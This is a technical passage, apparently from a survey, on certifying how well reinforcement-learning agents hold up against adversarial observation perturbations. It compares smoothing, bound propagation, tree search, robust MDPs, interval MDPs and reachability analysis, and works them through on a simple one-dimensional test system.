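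The true risk is far smaller than this.

The bound on the expected return is somewhat better. The position at step t depends only on the t observations before it, so the perturbations that affect it have a combined ℓ2 norm of at most 0.1·√t. Summing Φ(3.09 − √t/3) over 100 steps gives a certified return of about 75. As the horizon grows, the sum levels off at roughly (σ/ε)²·(Φ⁻¹(p)² + 1), so the method certifies only about 95 safe steps out of 1,000.

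In general, suppose the certified probability has to be at least q. Solving Φ⁻¹(p) − ε·√T/σ ≥ Φ⁻¹(q) for T gives

T ≤ (σ/ε)² · (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q))²

as long as p is larger than q. For the test system, this allows 85 steps at q = 0.5, 29 steps at q = 0.9 and only 5 at q = 0.99. More simulation helps slowly: 3 million episodes without a failure, a thousand times as many, would raise the limit at q = 0.5 from 85 to about 200 steps.

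More noise increases (σ/ε)², but it also makes the agent perform worse. At σ = 0.6, the noise alone pushes the vehicle out of the safe region in about 30% of 100-step episodes, and the certified probability for 100 steps drops from 0.40 to about 0.1.

The bound falls with T because it does not account for the vehicle's recovery. The policy halves any displacement at every step, so less than a thousandth of it is left after ten steps. The theorem uses only p, so it must also hold for a system in which every past perturbation still has its full effect.

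## Listing the actions an attacker could cause

A false observation can lower the return only by changing the agent's actions. If no perturbation within the budget changes any action, the return is the same as it would be without an attack. If an attack can change some actions, one can run the environment forward with every action the attacker could cause and take the lowest return. Unlike smoothing a whole episode, this method uses the agent's behavior in each state and the environment's response.

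The method suits agents that choose from a short list of actions, such as DQN agents, whose action values estimate the return after each action. The work therefore starts by determining which actions could have the highest value in a single decision.

### Bounds on the action values

Bound propagation starts with a range for each component of the observation and carries these ranges through the network layer by layer. The difficult part is the ReLU, which outputs its input z if z is positive and zero otherwise. If the range of z lies entirely on one side of zero, the ReLU is linear there and the method adds no error. If the range runs from a negative l to a positive u, the method encloses the ReLU between two parallel lines of slope u/(u − l). For a range from −1 to 1, these lines are z/2 and (z + 1)/2. At z = −1 the lower line gives −0.5, but the ReLU outputs 0. This error grows with the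 width of the range and carries over into later layers, so the bounds loosen quickly as the perturbation budget grows.

Replacing the ReLUs with straight lines gives each action value a lower bound that is linear in the observation, so the bound's minimum is easy to find. If the bound is 2·o₁ − 3·o₂ + 1 and each component of the observation can be off by up to 0.1, the minimum is 0.1 × (2 + 3) = 0.5 below the bound's value at the centre of the range.

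To certify an action, Zhang and colleagues subtract the best action's value from each other action's value and bound the result. If every difference stays below zero for all observations the attacker could report, the attacker cannot change the action. In 2020 they measured the share of actions they could certify over 50 episodes of four Atari games, when every pixel may change by one grey level. For agents trained with the same kind of bounds, the share was 100% in Pong and Freeway, 98.4% in BankHeist and 47.5% in RoadRunner.

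A low share of certified actions doesn't show that an agent is fragile. In RoadRunner, attacks did not reduce the score. In Pong, an agent trained against attacks instead of bounds kept its perfect score of 21 under attack. The method could not certify any of that agent's actions, because the bounds are tight enough only for networks trained to keep them tight.

The Pong result supports a lower bound on the agent's mean score under attack, which is a stronger claim than a list of certified actions. In all 50 episodes the agent scored 21 and every action was certified, so no permitted attack could have changed any of those games. If the 50 starts were independent random draws, then with 95% confidence at least 94% of all episodes would also score 21 with every action certified. Even if the agent lost all the remaining episodes 21–0, its mean score under attack would be at least 18.5. This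 bound covers full games, for which policy smoothing gave no useful bound, though the two methods measure the attacker's budget in different norms.

### Choosing actions by their lower bounds

*Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Everett, Lütjens and How, 2020) introduces CARRL, a method that uses the bounds to change the agent's decisions during the episode. The true state must lie within the budget of the received observation, so CARRL computes a lower bound on each action's value over every state in that range and takes the action with the highest bound. A robot that is unsure where a pedestrian stands will then choose a path that is acceptable for every possible position.

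CARRL also bounds how much value each decision can lose. The chosen action's value is below the best possible value by at most g, the highest upper bound among all actions minus the lower bound of the chosen one. If the network's values were exactly right and g never exceeded 0.1, the undiscounted return over T steps would be at most 0.1·T below the optimum. Trained networks are only approximately right, and if each value may be off by α, g grows by 2α. Everett and colleagues describe guaranteeing that training converges to the right values as an open problem.

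In CartPole, an attack of size 0.075 cut an ordinary agent's reward from 200 to 105, and CARRL brought it back to 200. The attack was designed to fool the ordinary agent, so one designed for CARRL might do more damage. Each decision took 0.68 milliseconds with CARRL instead of 0.24. Tighter but slower bounds led to the same action more than 99% of the time for budgets below 0.1. Very large budgets make the agent too cautious. When the robot allowed for a 2-metre error in a pedestrian's position, it ran away and never reached its goal.

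### Smoothed action values

Wu and colleagues certify actions without looking inside the network. Their agent averages each action value over many noisy copies of the observation and picks the action with the highest average. Let q₁ and q₂ be the averages for the best action and the runner-up, rescaled so that the lowest possible value is 0 and the highest is 1. As in image classification, a perturbation of Euclidean size δ can move Φ⁻¹(q) by at most δ/σ. At worst, the best action drops by this amount while the runner-up rises by it, so they cannot change places as long as δ is below

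r = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(q₁) − Φ⁻¹(q₂))

This r is the certified radius of the action. With q₁ = 0.60, q₂ = 0.50 and σ = 0.1, it is 0.05 × (0.253 − 0), or about 0.013. More noise increases the factor σ/2 but usually brings the averages closer together, so the radius is largest at some intermediate σ. *CROP* does not change how the agent is trained, while *CAMP in the Odyssey* (2025) trains agents to have a large certified radius.

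The averages are estimated from samples, so the method subtracts a margin from q₁ and adds it to q₂. For 10,000 samples at 95% confidence, the margin is 0.012, which lowers the radius in the example to 0.0096. If the two averages differ by less than twice the margin, the method cannot certify any radius.

The formula also needs the lowest and highest possible action values, which nobody knows exactly for a neural network. Wu and colleagues estimate them from sampled states and clip values to the estimated range. The certificate remains sound for an agent that clips its values the same way, but too wide a range brings q₁ and q₂ closer together and shrinks the radius.

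The theorem concerns exact averages, but the running agent estimates them from new samples at each step. When a perturbation is almost as large as the radius, the two averages nearly tie, and the estimates can rank them in the wrong order. An image classifier can then decline to answer, but an agent has to act. A strict guarantee would need an extra margin for this sampling error.

### Searching the tree of trajectories

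Each rival action has its own radius, found by substituting its average for q₂. If a third action in the example has an average of 0.30, its radius is about 0.039. Ignoring sampling error, an attacker with a budget below 0.013 cannot change the action, one with a budget between 0.013 and 0.039 could cause the second action, and one with a larger budget could cause any of the three.

Wu and colleagues' search algorithm, CROP-LoRE, uses these ordered radii to build a tree of possible episodes:

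1. Run one episode without an attack, and record its return.
2. At each state along the way, put every rival action into a queue, sorted by the budget at which it becomes possible.
3. Take the action with the smallest budget from the queue, return to the state where it arises, and play on from there.
4. At each new state, follow all actions that are possible at the current budget, and put the others into the queue.
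5. When no unexplored branch is left at this budget, record the lowest return found so far, and go back to step 3.

The search produces a certified return for every budget up to the largest one explored. For example, an agent scores 3 points without an attack, and the queue contains one action that becomes possible at 0.02 and another at 0.05. Below 0.02 the certified return is 3. At 0.02 the search follows the first action and reaches a state where another action becomes possible at 0.01. Both actions are therefore possible in that state, and they lead to final scores of 2 and 1, so the certified return drops to 1. At 0.05 the search also explores the second action in the queue. If rewards can't be negative, it can abandon this branch once the score there reaches 1, because the branch can no longer lower the minimum. The search also stores results for states it has already visited.

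The bound can be very tight because the attacker has a fresh budget at each step and can therefore cause any combination of the possible actions. If the lists of possible actions were exact, the lowest return in the tree would be the true worst case for that start. The bound also holds against an attacker who adapts during the episode, because the tree contains every sequence of actions they could cause.

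The tree grows exponentially with the number of vulnerable steps. With 3 possible actions at each of 20 vulnerable steps, there are 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, trajectories. Even BankHeist's rate of 98.4% certified actions leaves 20 vulnerable steps in an episode of 1,250 steps. Zhang and colleagues give the same argument against certifying returns this way, but for n steps with m actions each they print the number of trajectories as n^m, which would give only 8,000 here. The correct count is m^n.

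Smoothing a single state with 10,000 samples took Wu and colleagues at least 2 seconds. Doing this just once for each of 3.5 billion trajectories would take about 220 years. Their actual searches took between a few hours and five days.

### Results on four tasks

Wu and colleagues compared nine kinds of agent, including CARRL, an ordinary DQN, and agents trained with random noise, with attacks, or with the robust methods RADIAL and SA-DQN. Zhang and colleagues' SA-DQN has two versions, one trained with attacks and one with bounds. CARRL's bounds are practical only for small inputs, so the comparison includes it only in CartPole and in Highway, a driving simulation.

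| Task | Observation | Steps with action radii | Steps searched | Most robust agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | screen image | 500 | 200 | RADIAL |
| Pong | screen image | 500 | 200 | SA-DQN trained with bounds |
| CartPole | 4 measurements | 200 | 10 | CARRL, sometimes RADIAL |
| Highway | positions and speeds of 5 vehicles | 30 | 10 | CARRL at low noise, RADIAL at high noise |

Freeway gave the best results. With σ = 1.0, RADIAL's actions had a certified radius of about 1.6. Both SA-DQN agents exceeded a radius of 2.0 at σ = 4.0. The noise level that certifies the highest return depends on the budget. At a budget of 1.2, the search certified 2 points for RADIAL with σ = 0.75 but 1 point with σ = 1.0. At a budget of 0.001, it certified 3 points with σ = 0.005 for the SA-DQN agent trained with bounds, compared with 1 point at high noise.

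To check how tight the certificates were, Wu and colleagues attacked each agent from the same starting state that the search had used. For SA-DQN in Freeway, the certified return was close to the return under attack, even for large budgets. In CartPole, the two were equal unless the attack was large. In Highway, there were still clear gaps between them for RADIAL and CARRL at high noise. Some agents did equally well under attack but had very different certificates, so the attack alone would not have shown the difference between them.

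The CartPole result is less impressive than it looks. Ten steps with two possible actions at each step allow only 1,024 sequences, and a pole that starts upright takes about ten steps to tip over even if the agent always pushes the same way.

Pong was much harder, and the search found a certified return above zero only for small budgets and little noise. The Pong agents tolerate so little noise that, with 10,000 samples, no radius can exceed about 0.07, even if the best action has the highest possible value and the competing action has the lowest. Changing every pixel by one grey level has a Euclidean size of 0.33, which is far larger. Wu and colleagues tested Zhang and colleagues' published Pong agent, and bound propagation had already certified every action of that agent against this change.

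The search is harder still because the radius is smallest while the ball flies towards the opponent or has left the screen. The agent's choice hardly matters then, so the action values are nearly equal and the search has to branch, even though most of the branches lead to the same score. Pruning helps little because an agent wins a point only about every 80 steps, and the search can't drop a branch until that branch has earned as many points as the lowest return found so far. Once that lowest return is zero, the bound is vacuous.

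A certificate also doesn't mean that smoothing has made the agent more robust. Sun and colleagues found that earlier smoothed agents, including those of Wu and colleagues, earned no more reward under attack than agents without smoothing.

### Randomness, continuous actions and confidence

The search assumes a deterministic environment in which it can return to an earlier state and try another action. A simulator that can save and restore states is enough, so the search doesn't need the equations of motion. In a random environment, each action can lead to several next states, and the search would have to follow all of them and weigh them by their probabilities. A certificate that an attack can't change any action is easier to extend to random environments, because an attack that changes no action has no effect, whatever random events occur.

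Confidence is a more serious problem, because it shrinks with every state the search tests. An attacker with a per-step budget can perturb every observation, so a single path of 200 steps needs up to 200 tests. With 200 tests at α = 0.05 each, the value used in the experiments, the overall confidence is below 0.01%. Wu and colleagues expect few tests because real attackers can usually reach only a few steps, but their definition of the attacker allows perturbations at every step. The actual error rate is probably far lower because the margins are conservative, but the proof doesn't show this.

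To fix this and keep 95% confidence over a million tests, each test needs α = 0.00000005. With 10,000 samples, this raises the margin from 0.012 to 0.029, and the radius in the earlier example falls by less than half, from 0.0096 to 0.0053.

### The test system

The test system's action is −0.5 times the observation, so every error changes it, and the attacker can cause infinitely many actions. Rounding each action to the nearest 0.1, with ties going away from zero, makes the list finite. From a start at 0.5, the observation lies between 0.4 and 0.6, the action is −0.2 or −0.3, and the vehicle moves to 0.3 or 0.2. It is at most 0.3 from the centre after one step, 0.2 after two, and 0.1 from the third step on.

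The certified return is therefore T for any horizon T. Over 100 steps it is 100 out of 100, compared with about 75 from policy smoothing. At least two actions are possible at every position, so a plain tree search would have to examine more than a billion trajectories after 30 steps. But there are at most three distinct positions at each step, so a search that recognises repeated positions examines at most 300 in 100 steps.

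This proof holds only for a start at exactly 0.5, and searching from one start at a time can never cover every start from −0.5 to 0.5.

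## Computing the worst case with a robust decision process

Dynamic programming computes the worst case for every starting state at once. Working backward from the end of the episode, it first finds the lowest return an attacker can force from each state with one step left. It uses those values to find the lowest return with two steps left, and so on back to the start. Each state needs only one calculation per step, however many trajectories pass through it, so the work no longer grows exponentially with the horizon. The theory comes from robust MDPs, in which the transition probabilities are uncertain.

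### Uncertain transition probabilities

The value V(s) of a state s is the expected return from there on. If the policy takes action a in state s, the values satisfy the Bellman equation:

V(s) = r(s,a) + γ · Σ p(s′)·V(s′)

The sum runs over all next states s′, and p(s′) is the probability of moving to s′. In 2005, Iyengar and, in separate work, Nilim and El Ghaoui replaced the known probabilities with an uncertainty set U(s,a), which contains every distribution p that the designer considers possible. The robust Bellman equation takes the worst of them:

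V(s) = r(s,a) + γ · min { Σ p(s′)·V(s′) : p in U(s,a) }

To find the best policy and not just the value of a given one, take the maximum over all actions a as well.

The worst-case expected value is often easy to compute. Suppose an action leads to three states with values 10, 6 and 0. Their estimated probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and each may be off by up to 0.1. The estimates give an expected value of 6.8. The worst case moves 0.1 of probability from the best state to the worst, which gives 0.4 × 10 + 0.3 × 6 = 5.8. The general procedure, described in *Strongly Polynomial Time Complexity of Policy Iteration for L∞ Robust MDPs* (Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026), sorts the next states by value and shifts probability from the highest-valued states to the lowest-valued until it reaches the limits.

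The equation takes a separate minimum for each state and action. This is correct only if the attacker can choose the probabilities for each state and action independently, a property called (s,a)-rectangularity. Many real uncertainties lack it. A robot's unknown mass, for example, is the same in every state, but a rectangular model allows the robot to be heavy in one state and light in the next. The bound is still sound, because the model only gives the attacker more options, but it may be lower than the true worst case.

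*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) gives an example of how much it can matter whether the uncertain probabilities for different actions are linked. One action leads to a good state with probability p and to a bad state otherwise, and a second action has the two probabilities swapped. The agent then returns to the start and chooses again. Suppose p could be anything from 0 to 1. If the same p applies to both actions, an agent that flips a coin to choose between them reaches the good state half the time, whatever p is, while an agent that always takes the same action may never reach it. If the attacker can pick a different p for each action, even the agent that flips a coin may never reach the good state. Uncertainty sets that link the actions within a state, but not across states, are called s-rectangular, and the best policy for them may have to be random.

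### How hard robust MDPs are to solve

If the uncertainty can link different states in any way, even evaluating a fixed policy is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. *Towards Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) credits this result to Wiesemann and colleagues (2013). *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) shows that the result doesn't apply when a p-norm limits the deviation from the estimated probabilities, and gives a method for evaluating policies in this case. *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026) proves that finding a nearly optimal policy is NP-hard when the transition probabilities are rectangular but a finite set of costs links different states.

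Rectangular sets are much easier, and three results from 2026 have largely settled by how much. In *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics*, Suilen and Pérez (2026) prove that for (s,a)-rectangular sets described by linear inequalities, evaluating a fixed policy takes polynomial time for any discount factor. Finding the best policy also takes polynomial time if the discount factor is fixed in advance. If the discount factor can be arbitrarily close to 1, a polynomial-time algorithm for finding the best policy would also solve parity games, a problem from logic with no known polynomial-time algorithm.

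The other two results concern strongly polynomial algorithms, in which the number of arithmetic operations doesn't depend on how many digits the probabilities have. For a fixed discount factor, Asadi and colleagues found such an algorithm for sets in which every probability out of a given state and action may be off by the same amount. *Linear Programming Representations and Strongly Polynomial Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Zhong and Ye, 2026) extends this result to separate upper and lower limits for each probability, and to several other kinds of set. It also formulates the whole problem as a single linear program, which standard software can solve. Under s-rectangularity, no such linear program exists in general, because the best value can be irrational even when all the inputs are fractions.

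### The attacker's decision problem

In the SA-MDP, B(s) is the set of states the attacker may report when the true state is s, and π(a|ŝ) is the probability that the agent takes action a when it observes ŝ. For a fixed policy, Zhang and colleagues give the following equation for the worst-case value:

V(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σ π(a|ŝ) · Σ p(s′|s,a) · [ r(s,a,s′) + γ·V(s′) ]

The first sum runs over actions and the second over next states. The reported state ŝ appears only in the policy.

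We can solve the equation by starting with a guess for every V(s), such as zero, inserting the guesses on the right, and repeating with the results. This converges for any γ below 1. If two sets of guesses differ by at most d in every state, then for any report ŝ the right-hand sides differ by at most γ·d, because they average the guesses and multiply them by γ. The minima over ŝ can't differ by more than that. Each round therefore multiplies the largest error by at most γ. At γ = 0.99, about 460 rounds reduce the error to at most 1% of its initial size. For a fixed horizon of T steps, T rounds starting from zero give the exact answer, even without discounting.

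Stopping early can make the result unsound. Zhang and colleagues' algorithm stops when no value changes by more than a chosen threshold in one round, but the remaining error can be up to γ/(1−γ) times the threshold, which is 99 times at γ = 0.99. If rewards can't be negative and all guesses start at zero, stopping early is still sound, because the values approach the solution from below and every round gives a valid lower bound. In other cases, the possible error has to be subtracted from the computed value to get a valid certificate.

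For the attacker, the equation describes an ordinary MDP in which the agent is part of the environment. The attacker sees the true state, chooses a report, and receives the negative of the agent's reward. Standard theory then guarantees that some best attack always makes the same report in the same state. Zhang and colleagues left attackers who react to the past for future work, but a decision maker who sees the current state of an ordinary MDP gains nothing by remembering earlier ones. The certificate therefore holds against these attackers too, as long as the agent's policy uses only the current observation.

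The same equation also describes a rectangular robust MDP. In each true state, every permitted report produces one distribution over next states, and these distributions form that state's uncertainty set. Under a per-step budget, the reports available in one state don't depend on earlier reports, so the sets are rectangular. Evaluating a fixed policy under false observations is therefore no harder than evaluating it under rectangular uncertainty about the dynamics.

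In *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning*, McMahan, Wu and colleagues (2023) extend this to attackers who can also change the true state, the agent's action or its reward. They divide each step into four stages, one for each kind of interference, and show that an attacker can still find the best attack in polynomial time. In their example, an agent crosses a 10 × 10 grid with lava on some cells, and the attacker can interfere only in two unmonitored corner regions. The agent's best route scored 3 without an attack. Falsifying observations lowered the score to −100 by leading the agent into lava, and changing actions lowered it to −160.

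### A budget for the whole episode

A whole-episode budget violates rectangularity because a large perturbation leaves less budget for later ones. Adding the remaining budget to the state restores rectangularity. For a Euclidean budget B, the attacker's state is a pair (s, b), where b starts at B². A perturbation δ must satisfy ‖δ‖² ≤ b, and the next state is (s′, b − ‖δ‖²). The current state then determines which perturbations are available, so the Bellman equation applies as before.

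Tracking the remaining budget b multiplies the number of states. If the calculation stores b in 100 levels, it has 100 times as many states, and it must round b up to stay sound. A limit on the number of false observations needs fewer states. If the attacker may corrupt at most 5 observations in the episode, b takes only the values 0 to 5. Similarly, "lightning does not strike twice" sets in robust MDPs limit how often the transition probabilities may deviate from their usual values.

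Agents with memory need a similar extension. McMahan and colleagues add whatever the agent remembers to the attacker's state. If an agent uses its last five observations and each can take 20 values, the four remembered ones multiply the number of states by 20⁴, or 160,000.

### Finding the best policy

Finding the policy with the best worst case is much harder than evaluating a given one. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with three states arranged in a circle. The agent can stay or move on to the next state. It earns 1 for moving on from the first state or for staying in either of the other two, and nothing otherwise. The attacker may report any state, and γ is 0.99. The table shows what different policies guarantee from each starting state. The first four rows are Zhang and colleagues' results, and the last two follow from the same rules.

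| Policy | First state | Second state | Third state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the first state, stay in the others | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move on | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
| Flip a coin at every step | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Stay with probability 0.9 | 60.7 | 65.9 | 63.4 |
| Move 0, 1 or 2 times at random, then stay for good | 66.3 | 66.3 | 66.3 |

The first policy is the best one without an attack and earns 100 from every state. Under attack, it and every other deterministic policy that reacts to its observations earn nothing, because the attacker can always trigger the wrong action. The only two deterministic policies that earn anything under attack ignore their observations, and each guarantees less than the coin flip from at least one state. A random policy can therefore be better than every deterministic one when each is judged by its worst starting state, which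 never happens in an ordinary MDP.

Also, no stationary policy, meaning one that always reacts to the same observation in the same way, is best from every state. To earn 100 from the second and third states, the agent must stay no matter what it observes, and then it earns nothing from the first state. A designer therefore has to decide which starting states matter most.

The last policy in the table isn't stationary, because it has to remember how many times it has moved. It guarantees 66 from every starting state. No stationary policy can guarantee more than about 61, because an attacker who always reports the same state forces the agent to use the same probabilities everywhere. In 2021, Zhang and colleagues found in experiments with simulated robots that memory can make neural-network agents more robust too.

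Finding the best defence is hard because the agent has to respond to a report without knowing which true state produced it. A change that helps in one possible state may hurt in another, so one can't pick the best action separately for each state, as one can in a robust MDP. McMahan and colleagues prove that finding even a nearly optimal defence against false observations is NP-hard. If the agent sees the true state and the attacker can use only the other kinds of interference, finding the best defence takes polynomial time. In the lava grid, their defence algorithm found a route between the two unmonitored regions that still scored 3. Certifying an existing agent avoids this problem because it requires only evaluating that agent.

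### A bound from changes in the action probabilities

The exact calculation requires knowing how the environment responds to every action. A cruder bound uses only the policy and the size of the rewards. It depends on how much a false observation can change the action probabilities, measured by total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same set of actions. Let D be the largest distance between π(·|s) and π(·|ŝ) over all states s and permitted reports ŝ.

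To derive the bound, imagine running the same episode with and without an attack. At each step, the two random actions can be matched up so that they differ with probability at most D. Until they first differ, both runs pass through the same states and collect the same rewards. If they first differ at step t, each reward from then on can differ by at most 2·r_max, where r_max is the largest absolute reward. With discounting, this adds up to at most 2·r_max·γ^t/(1−γ). The probability that the first difference comes at step t is at most D, so summing over all steps gives

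loss ≤ D · 2·r_max / (1−γ)²

At γ = 0.99, the factor multiplying D is 20,000·r_max. In Zhang and colleagues' version of the bound, the factor is 2·[1 + γ/(1−γ)²]·r_max, or about 19,800·r_max, which is slightly too small. Suppose an agent earns 1 per step until its first wrong action and −1 per step from then on. If an attack causes a wrong action with probability 0.00001 per step, the agent loses 0.1998, but their bound on the loss is only 0.1980. The 1% difference doesn't matter in practice, because both bounds are extremely loose.

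The largest possible return is 100·r_max, so if rewards can't be negative, the bound is vacuous once D exceeds 0.5%. Accounting for the smaller range of non-negative rewards halves the factor and raises this limit to 1%. For an agent that always takes the same action on the same observation, D is either 0 or 1, so the bound is vacuous unless D is 0, in which case attacks have no effect.

The derivation can be tightened because the two runs can first differ at only one step. The loss is then at most a fraction D/(1 − γ + γ·D) of the largest possible loss. If rewards are never negative, D = 1%, and the agent earns the maximum return of 100·r_max without an attack, this bound certifies a return of about 50·r_max under attack, while the simpler bound certifies nothing.

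The bound is useless as a certificate, but Zhang and colleagues used it mainly to justify a training method that penalises large changes in the action probabilities. For a simulated humanoid robot, this method raised the average reward under the strongest of five attacks from 884 to 6,074.

*Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (Pedley, Etheridge and colleagues, 2025) builds on the same bound. It replaces D with c·L·ε, where ε is the perturbation budget, c depends on how random the agent's actions are, and L is the product of the sizes of the neural network's weight matrices. Pruning sets some of the weights to zero, usually to make the network smaller and faster. This can't increase the size of any matrix, so it can't worsen the bound.

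Despite the paper's title, pruning can make the agent less robust even when it lowers L. Suppose a network computes 5x − 5x from its input x, using two separate paths. Its output is always zero, so no false observation can change it. Pruning the second path lowers L from 10 to about 7, but the output becomes 5x, which changes with every perturbation.

The bound is also far too loose to certify typical networks. For an agent whose actions have random noise with a standard deviation of 1, a budget of ε = 0.075, γ = 0.99 and no negative rewards, the bound is vacuous unless L is below about 0.17. A network with three layers of size 2 each has L = 8. Pedley and colleagues acknowledge that the bound can be loose in practice.

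They also split the pruned agent's shortfall under attack into the original agent's shortfall without an attack, the loss from pruning, and the loss from the attack. Pruning more weights tends to increase the loss from pruning but lowers the bound on the loss from the attack, which suggests that a moderate amount is best. Their experiments on three simulated robots support this. In these experiments, they report up to 25% more robustness while the agents kept at least 95% of their normal performance. These results come from actual attacks and are not certificates.

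### Continuous states and interval MDPs

The exact calculation needs a finite list of states, but positions and speeds are continuous. Dividing the state space into cells and treating each cell as a single state gives a finite list, but calculating only from the centre of each cell would be unsound. Suppose a vehicle drifts outwards by 0.04 per step and the cells are 0.1 wide. One step from the centre of a cell ends in the same cell, so in the calculation the vehicle would never leave it, even though after 25 steps it has actually travelled a distance of 1.

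An interval MDP avoids this error by using a range for each transition probability. For every pair of cells, it records the lowest and highest probability of moving from the first to the second, over all points in the first cell and all permitted perturbations. The true probabilities lie within these limits. The calculation then lets the attacker choose any probabilities within the limits that add up to 1, using the sorting procedure described above. This gives the attacker more freedom than a real attacker has, so the computed value can be too low but never too high. Smaller cells narrow the ranges and usually tighten the bound.

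Bound propagation can compute the range of actions a neural-network policy might take from a given cell. The equations of motion turn this into a range of next states. Loose bounds on the network widen the intervals, but the result remains sound.

### The test system

For the test system, the calculation divides the safe region from −1 to 1 into 20 cells of width 0.1. From a position x, the vehicle moves to 0.5·x − 0.5·e, where the error e lies between −0.1 and 0.1. From the cell between 0.4 and 0.5, it ends up between 0.15 and 0.30, and the calculation takes the lowest value among the cells that overlap this range. Even from the outermost cells, the vehicle ends up no further than 0.55 from the centre, so it never leaves the safe region, and each round adds exactly 1 to the value of every cell.

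After T rounds, the certified return is T from every start in the safe region, which includes every start between −0.5 and 0.5. The tree search in the last section proved this only for a start at exactly 0.5 with rounded actions. For 100 steps, the grid calculation updates just 2,000 values.

The total variation bound is much weaker. It is vacuous for the original policy, which is deterministic. With the noise from the smoothing section (σ = 0.3), the actions have a standard deviation of 0.15 and an observation error of 0.1 shifts their mean by 0.05, so D = 0.13. At γ = 0.99, Zhang and colleagues' bound allows a loss of about 2,600, although the return can't exceed 100. Even the tighter version certifies a return of only about 6.

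An interval MDP works far better for the noisy policy, even with only two cells. Call the region within 0.6 of the centre the inner zone, and the rest of the safe region the outer zone. From the outer zone, an attack can bring the average next position to at most 0.55, three standard deviations from the edge of the safe region. The other limits follow in the same way:

| Current zone | Highest probability of becoming unsafe | Highest probability of being in the outer zone next |
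|---|---|---|
| Inner | 0.000007 | 0.048 |
| Outer | 0.00135 | 0.37 |

In the worst case, all these probabilities take their highest values. The vehicle then spends about 7% of its time in the outer zone, and the risk of leaving the safe region is about 0.0001 per step. The certified probability of staying safe is 0.99 for 100 steps and 0.90 for 1,000 steps, while policy smoothing certified 0.40 for 100 steps and almost nothing for 1,000. The certified return for 1,000 steps is about 950, compared with about 95 for policy smoothing. Both methods analyse the same noisy agent, but only the interval MDP accounts for the vehicle steering back towards the centre after each disturbance.

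### The cost of more dimensions

The test system has only one dimension. With 20 cells per dimension, a 6-dimensional system needs 20⁶, or 64 million, cells, and storing an 8-byte value for each takes about half a gigabyte of memory. A 12-dimensional system needs about 4 × 10¹⁵ cells and 33 million gigabytes. Halving the width of the cells to tighten the bound multiplies their number by 64 in 6 dimensions and by 4,096 in 12. The simulated humanoid's state has 376 dimensions, far too many for any grid.

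Hamilton-Jacobi methods also compute values on a grid, so they have the same growth. For larger systems, one can still train an attacker on the decision problem described above, but this gives only an upper bound on the worst-case return.

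## Tracking every reachable state through the policy and the dynamics

Reachability analysis follows only the states that the agent can reach from its permitted starting states, whereas a grid has to cover the whole state space, including regions the agent never enters. The analysis encloses the starting states in a simple shape, such as a box, and works out where this shape goes at each step. Storing a box takes only two numbers per dimension, so memory is not the obstacle it is for a grid. However, every step can add error to the enclosure, and these errors can grow until the bound is useless.

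### The basic loop

The calculation begins with the set of permitted starting states and repeats four steps:

1. Add the observation error. If the position lies between 0.2 and 0.4 and the error is at most 0.1, the agent observes something between 0.1 and 0.5.
2. Enclose the actions the policy could take on these observations, for example by bound propagation.
3. Enclose the next states, allowing for every combination of state, action and outside disturbance that the enclosures permit.
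4. Check whether the new set overlaps the unsafe set. If it doesn't, continue from the new set.

If no enclosure up to step T overlaps the unsafe set, no permitted attack can cause a failure within T steps. The proof covers all permitted starting states. It also covers attackers who react to the agent, because each step allows for every permitted error regardless of what happened before. The system is proven to reach a goal if the enclosure at some step lies entirely inside the goal region.

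If the computed set of reachable states overlaps the unsafe set, the result is inconclusive, because the system may not be able to reach the overlapping states. Proving a failure requires finding a specific starting state and sequence of errors that cause it. CORA, a reachability program from the Technical University of Munich, looks for such failures with random simulations. According to Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, CORA then repeats any failing run with set calculations, because an ordinary simulation is not a proof.

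### How a safe system can look unsafe

In the test system, starting positions between −0.5 and 0.5 lead to observations between −0.6 and 0.6, and so to actions between −0.3 and 0.3. A program that stores only the range of positions and the range of actions has to allow for a vehicle at 0.5 that steers outwards by another 0.3, so it puts the next position between −0.8 and 0.8. However, the real agent at 0.5 observes at least 0.4, so it always steers inwards by at least 0.2.

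The remedy is to store how the action depends on the position. The action always lies within 0.05 of −0.5·x, so the next position lies within 0.05 of 0.5·x. If r is the largest possible distance from the centre, the two calculations give

- r(t+1) = r(t) + 0.5·(r(t) + 0.1) = 1.5·r(t) + 0.05 with separate ranges, and
- r(t+1) = 0.5·r(t) + 0.05 with the dependence kept.

| Step | Separate ranges | Dependence kept |
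|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 1.93 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 34.5 | 0.1004 |

With separate ranges, the enclosure leaves the safe region at step 2 and the result is inconclusive. With the dependence kept, it shrinks towards 0.1. The bounds in the second column are also exact, because an attacker who starts the vehicle at 0.5 and always makes it look 0.1 closer to the centre drives it through 0.3, 0.2 and 0.15. Each enclosure in that column lies inside the one before, so the vehicle stays safe for any number of steps. Invariant sets are based on the same idea.

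### Boxes around rotating sets

Boxes cause another error, known as the wrapping effect, when a system has two or more dimensions. Suppose a square set of states turns by 45 degrees at each step without changing size. The smallest upright box around the turned square is √2 times as wide. If the program continues from this box, the next one is √2 times as wide again. After eight steps the true set is back where it started, but the box is 16 times as wide.

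Shorter steps make this worse. With one-degree steps, each box is only 1.7% wider than the last, but after the 360 steps of a full turn, the box is about 480 times as wide as the true set.

Wrapping error occurs even if the program calculates every step exactly, so tracking how the action depends on the state doesn't prevent it. The test system has only one dimension, where an interval fits the reachable set exactly, so it has no wrapping error and its blow-up comes entirely from the lost link between position and action.

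### Shapes that fit better

Linear bound propagation can avoid both errors by postponing the conversion into ranges. It expresses the current state in terms of the starting state and all the errors so far. In the test system, two steps give

x(2) = 0.25·x(0) − 0.25·e(0) − 0.5·e(1)

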